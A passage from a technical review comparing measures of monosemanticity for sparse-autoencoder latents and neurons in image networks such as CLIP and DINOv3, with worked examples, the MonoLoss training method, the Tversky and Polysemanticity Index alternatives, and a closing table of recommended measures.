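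Fluctuating background activation may explain much of the gap between neurons and latents. Rescaling removes a constant background but not one that varies from image to image. If the example latent had a variable background that averaged 1% of its maximum on the other 49,980 images, pairs involving those images would outweigh the 190 original pairs, and the score would fall from 0.44 to 0.30, the similarity of unrelated images. CLIP's ordinary neurons can have positive or negative activations, so after rescaling a typical image probably lies near the middle of the range. A score of 0.01 is then roughly the average similarity of all images, and a poor guide to the neuron's strongest responses. The comparison would be fairer if all but the highest activations were set to zero before scoring, for both neurons and latents.

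Human judgements support the score for strong activations. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants, with three answers per question. The majority agreed with the score on 79.0% of questions. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Since chance is 50%, people can barely see a difference of less than 0.1 between two neurons. The participants saw only the top images, so the study doesn't test whether weaker activations are coherent.

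For rarely firing latents, the score has a clear advantage over the CSI and purity because it doesn't involve choosing a best class. The expected score of a latent that fires at random is the average similarity of random image pairs, whether the latent fires on two images or 2,000. Rare latents therefore don't inflate a layer's average by chance. Individual scores are still unreliable when few images activate a latent, because two images give only one similarity. A latent that fires on a single image has no pairs, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give it a score of 0.

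### Four latents compared

The differences between the measures are clearest when several latents fire on the same number of images. Each of these fires equally on 20 images, and the similarities are again 0.9 for images that are alike and 0.3 for the rest:

| Images that activate the latent | CSI | Purity | Coverage | Weighted CSI | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from class A, 10 from other classes | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
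| 20 from class A | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| One from each of 20 classes, all alike | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| One from each of 20 classes, nothing in common | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The CSI compares average responses and is high for all four latents, including the last, which has no preference at all. Purity measures how reliably a latent's firing indicates the class, and coverage measures how much of the class the latent fires on. The weighted CSI tracks coverage here because the CSI is close to 1 for all four latents. Only the MonoSemanticity Score distinguishes the last two latents, one of which might detect night scenes.

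Embedding similarity would fail to separate images that share a feature from random images if the feature were small. Embeddings describe whole images, so photographs that share only a striped scarf may have embeddings no more similar than those of random photographs.

The score can also be fairly high for a polysemantic latent. If 10 of the 20 images showed clocks and 10 showed cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 between them, the score would be 0.58. A latent whose images all had a similarity of 0.5 to each other would score lower, although it might respond to one broad feature.

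### Training on the score

Computing the MonoSemanticity Score pair by pair is slow, because 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a way to get exactly the same result in one pass over the images. For each latent, the method keeps three running totals:

*u* = Σ *a*ₙ, *v* = Σ *a*ₙ², **w** = Σ *a*ₙ**h**ₙ

Here **h**ₙ is the embedding of image *n*, scaled to length 1. The squared length of **w** contains every pair twice, plus *v* from pairing each image with itself. The same is true of *u*² without the similarities. The score is therefore

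MS = (‖**w**‖² − *v*) / (*u*² − *v*).

For the example latent, *u* and *v* are both 20 and ‖**w**‖² is 188, which gives 168/380, or 0.44 again. On 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of about 25 minutes.

This makes the score fast enough to compute during training. The added loss, MonoLoss, is 1 minus the average score of the active latents in a batch, and it lengthened training by about 4%. For one CLIP autoencoder, it raised the average score from 0.361 to 0.514 and barely changed reconstruction quality. The improvement was often largest at weak activations. Without the loss, one latent responded most strongly to polar bears but also responded weakly to sports and food. With the loss, it responded mostly to bears at all activation levels.

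A higher score is not independent evidence of monosemanticity if the network was trained to raise that score. Class purity is a separate check, and it rose in all 12 combinations of image network and autoencoder, with the largest rise from 0.152 to 0.723. But a latent with a purity of 0.723 can fire on at most 69 images in the ImageNet validation set, so many latents in that combination must have started firing rarely. Some of the gain in purity may therefore come from latents responding to fewer images rather than from the separation of unrelated features.

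There are other signs of this. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied the loss directly while fine-tuning image classifiers, the networks overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. Adding a layer for the loss to act on stopped this overfitting. Even then, in one comparison of neurons with the same rank, the neuron trained with the loss fired on 73 images, compared with 2,837 for the one trained without it.

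The loss also does little to help the rarest features directly, because it leaves out any latent that fires on fewer than two images in a batch. With batches of 2,048 images, a latent that fires on one image in 10,000 would be included in only about 2% of batches.

### When the embeddings are uneven

Some image networks give nearly all images similar embeddings, which inflates the MonoSemanticity Score. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another network that combines images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3 (trained on images alone). A latent that fired at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP's embeddings and 0.07 with DINOv3's. In the paper's experiments, CLIP's embeddings gave the highest scores and DINOv3's the lowest,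 whichever network the autoencoder had been trained on.

A simple correction is to subtract the average similarity of random pairs, *s̄*, and divide by the largest possible gain:

corrected score = (MS − *s̄*) / (1 − *s̄*)

If *s̄* is 0.3, the example latent's corrected score is 0.20. With the correction, a latent that fires at random scores about 0 in every network, but other differences between the embeddings remain.

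Filus and Pokuciński instead dropped the external network in their Tversky Monosemanticity Score. They represent each image by the set of latents it activates, counting a latent as active if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of active latents they share, divided by the number active on at least one of them. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

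Suppose every image activates 20 latents. If two images of class A share eight of them, their similarity is 8/32 = 0.25. If other pairs share two, their similarity is 2/38 = 0.05, and the example latent scores about 0.10. Scores on this scale are generally low. For example, one DINOv3 autoencoder averaged 0.084.

The score relies on the assumption that a coherent feature appears in a consistent context. This holds for bird wings, which usually appear with beaks and feathers. But the score penalises a pure detector of the colour red, because red things appear with almost anything. A latent with no coherent feature could also score highly if its images happened to share a background such as grass. Here too, a latent that fires on only one image has no pairs to compare.

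The Tversky score mostly agrees with the MonoSemanticity Score. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 autoencoders on each network and compared the two scores latent by latent. The rank correlation was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 DINOv3 autoencoders, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. This fits the idea that CLIP's uneven embeddings distort the MonoSemanticity Score, but it doesn't prove that the Tversky score is more accurate.

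They also tested whether concepts are easier to remove from autoencoders with higher scores. For each autoencoder, they trained a simple classifier on the latents, deleted the latents with the largest weights for a class and measured the fall in accuracy on that class. After four deletions in the CLIP autoencoders, the fall correlated at 0.86 with the average Tversky score and 0.65 with the average MonoSemanticity Score. For DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 with the Tversky score and 0.89 with the MonoSemanticity Score.

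These correlations compare whole autoencoders that allowed between 10 and 64 active latents per image. Deleting a few latents removes more of the information when only 10 are active, and having fewer active latents may also raise the monosemanticity scores. The correlations could therefore arise without a direct link between monosemanticity and removal. Comparing autoencoders with equal numbers of active latents would test this.

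### Looking for separate groups of images

The Polysemanticity Index of Gupta and Kumar addresses the clock-and-cauliflower problem by looking for clusters among a channel's top 50 patches. It multiplies their scores for cluster separation (*S*), class labels (*Q*) and verbal descriptions (*D*), and a high value means polysemantic:

PSI = *Ŝ* × *Q̂* × *D̂*

The hats indicate that the components are null-calibrated. Gupta and Kumar express each component as a number of standard deviations above its average on randomised data, then convert it to a value between 0 and 1. At chance level, each component is 0.5 and the index is 0.125.

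The index separated real channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 from randomised ones with an AUROC of 0.987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The cluster component alone reached 1.000, which is hard to explain because its randomised data are as clustered as the real data.

The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original ranking. For the description component, changing the network that encodes the text gave a rank correlation of 0.21. That component measures the gap between a cluster's best and second-best matches among 1,602 phrases. Since the list contains six wordings of each concept, the top two matches may be versions of the same description.

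Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most activating patch in an image with other patches. Patches from the same cluster raised the channel's activation, but patches from its other cluster lowered it. They take this as confirmation that the clusters are real. But a polysemantic channel should also respond strongly to patches from the other cluster, so the result supports polysemanticity less than it seems to.

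A more basic problem is that rare latents may have too few active patches to fill the top 50. The example latent fires on only 20 images, so if each supplies one patch, the other 30 have zero activation and their selection is arbitrary. Clustering only the active patches would avoid this, but 20 patches are very few for finding up to five clusters. The index also needs class labels, so it can't replace the MonoSemanticity Score on unlabeled data.

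### Asking a model to judge

A language model that accepts images can judge a latent's top images directly, as GPT-5.4 did for the neurons that Dravid and colleagues studied. They report that, as predicted, Rosetta neurons (those with close counterparts in other models) became increasingly monosemantic as models grew. A judge can recognise a shared texture or small object that an embedding misses, and it needs no labels. But if a latent is active on fewer images than the judge is shown, the remaining images are arbitrary and the latent will seem incoherent. Showing only active images, including some with weak activations, would make the test fairer for sparse latents.

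### Which measure to use

These recommendations assume latents that are exactly zero when off:

| Purpose | Measure | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Finding class detectors | Plain purity and coverage, reported separately | The number of activating images, and shuffled labels if it is small |
| Finding any coherent feature | MonoSemanticity Score, corrected for the similarity of random pairs | Images from the whole range of activation, for separate groups and small shared details |
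| Comparing layers | The same corrected score, with one external network and one image set for every layer | The distribution of scores, dead latents and firing rates |
| Screening latents that fire on a few images | The number of activating images first, then the MonoSemanticity Score compared with random sets of the same size | More data for latents with ten or fewer activating images, and a stricter threshold for large dictionaries |
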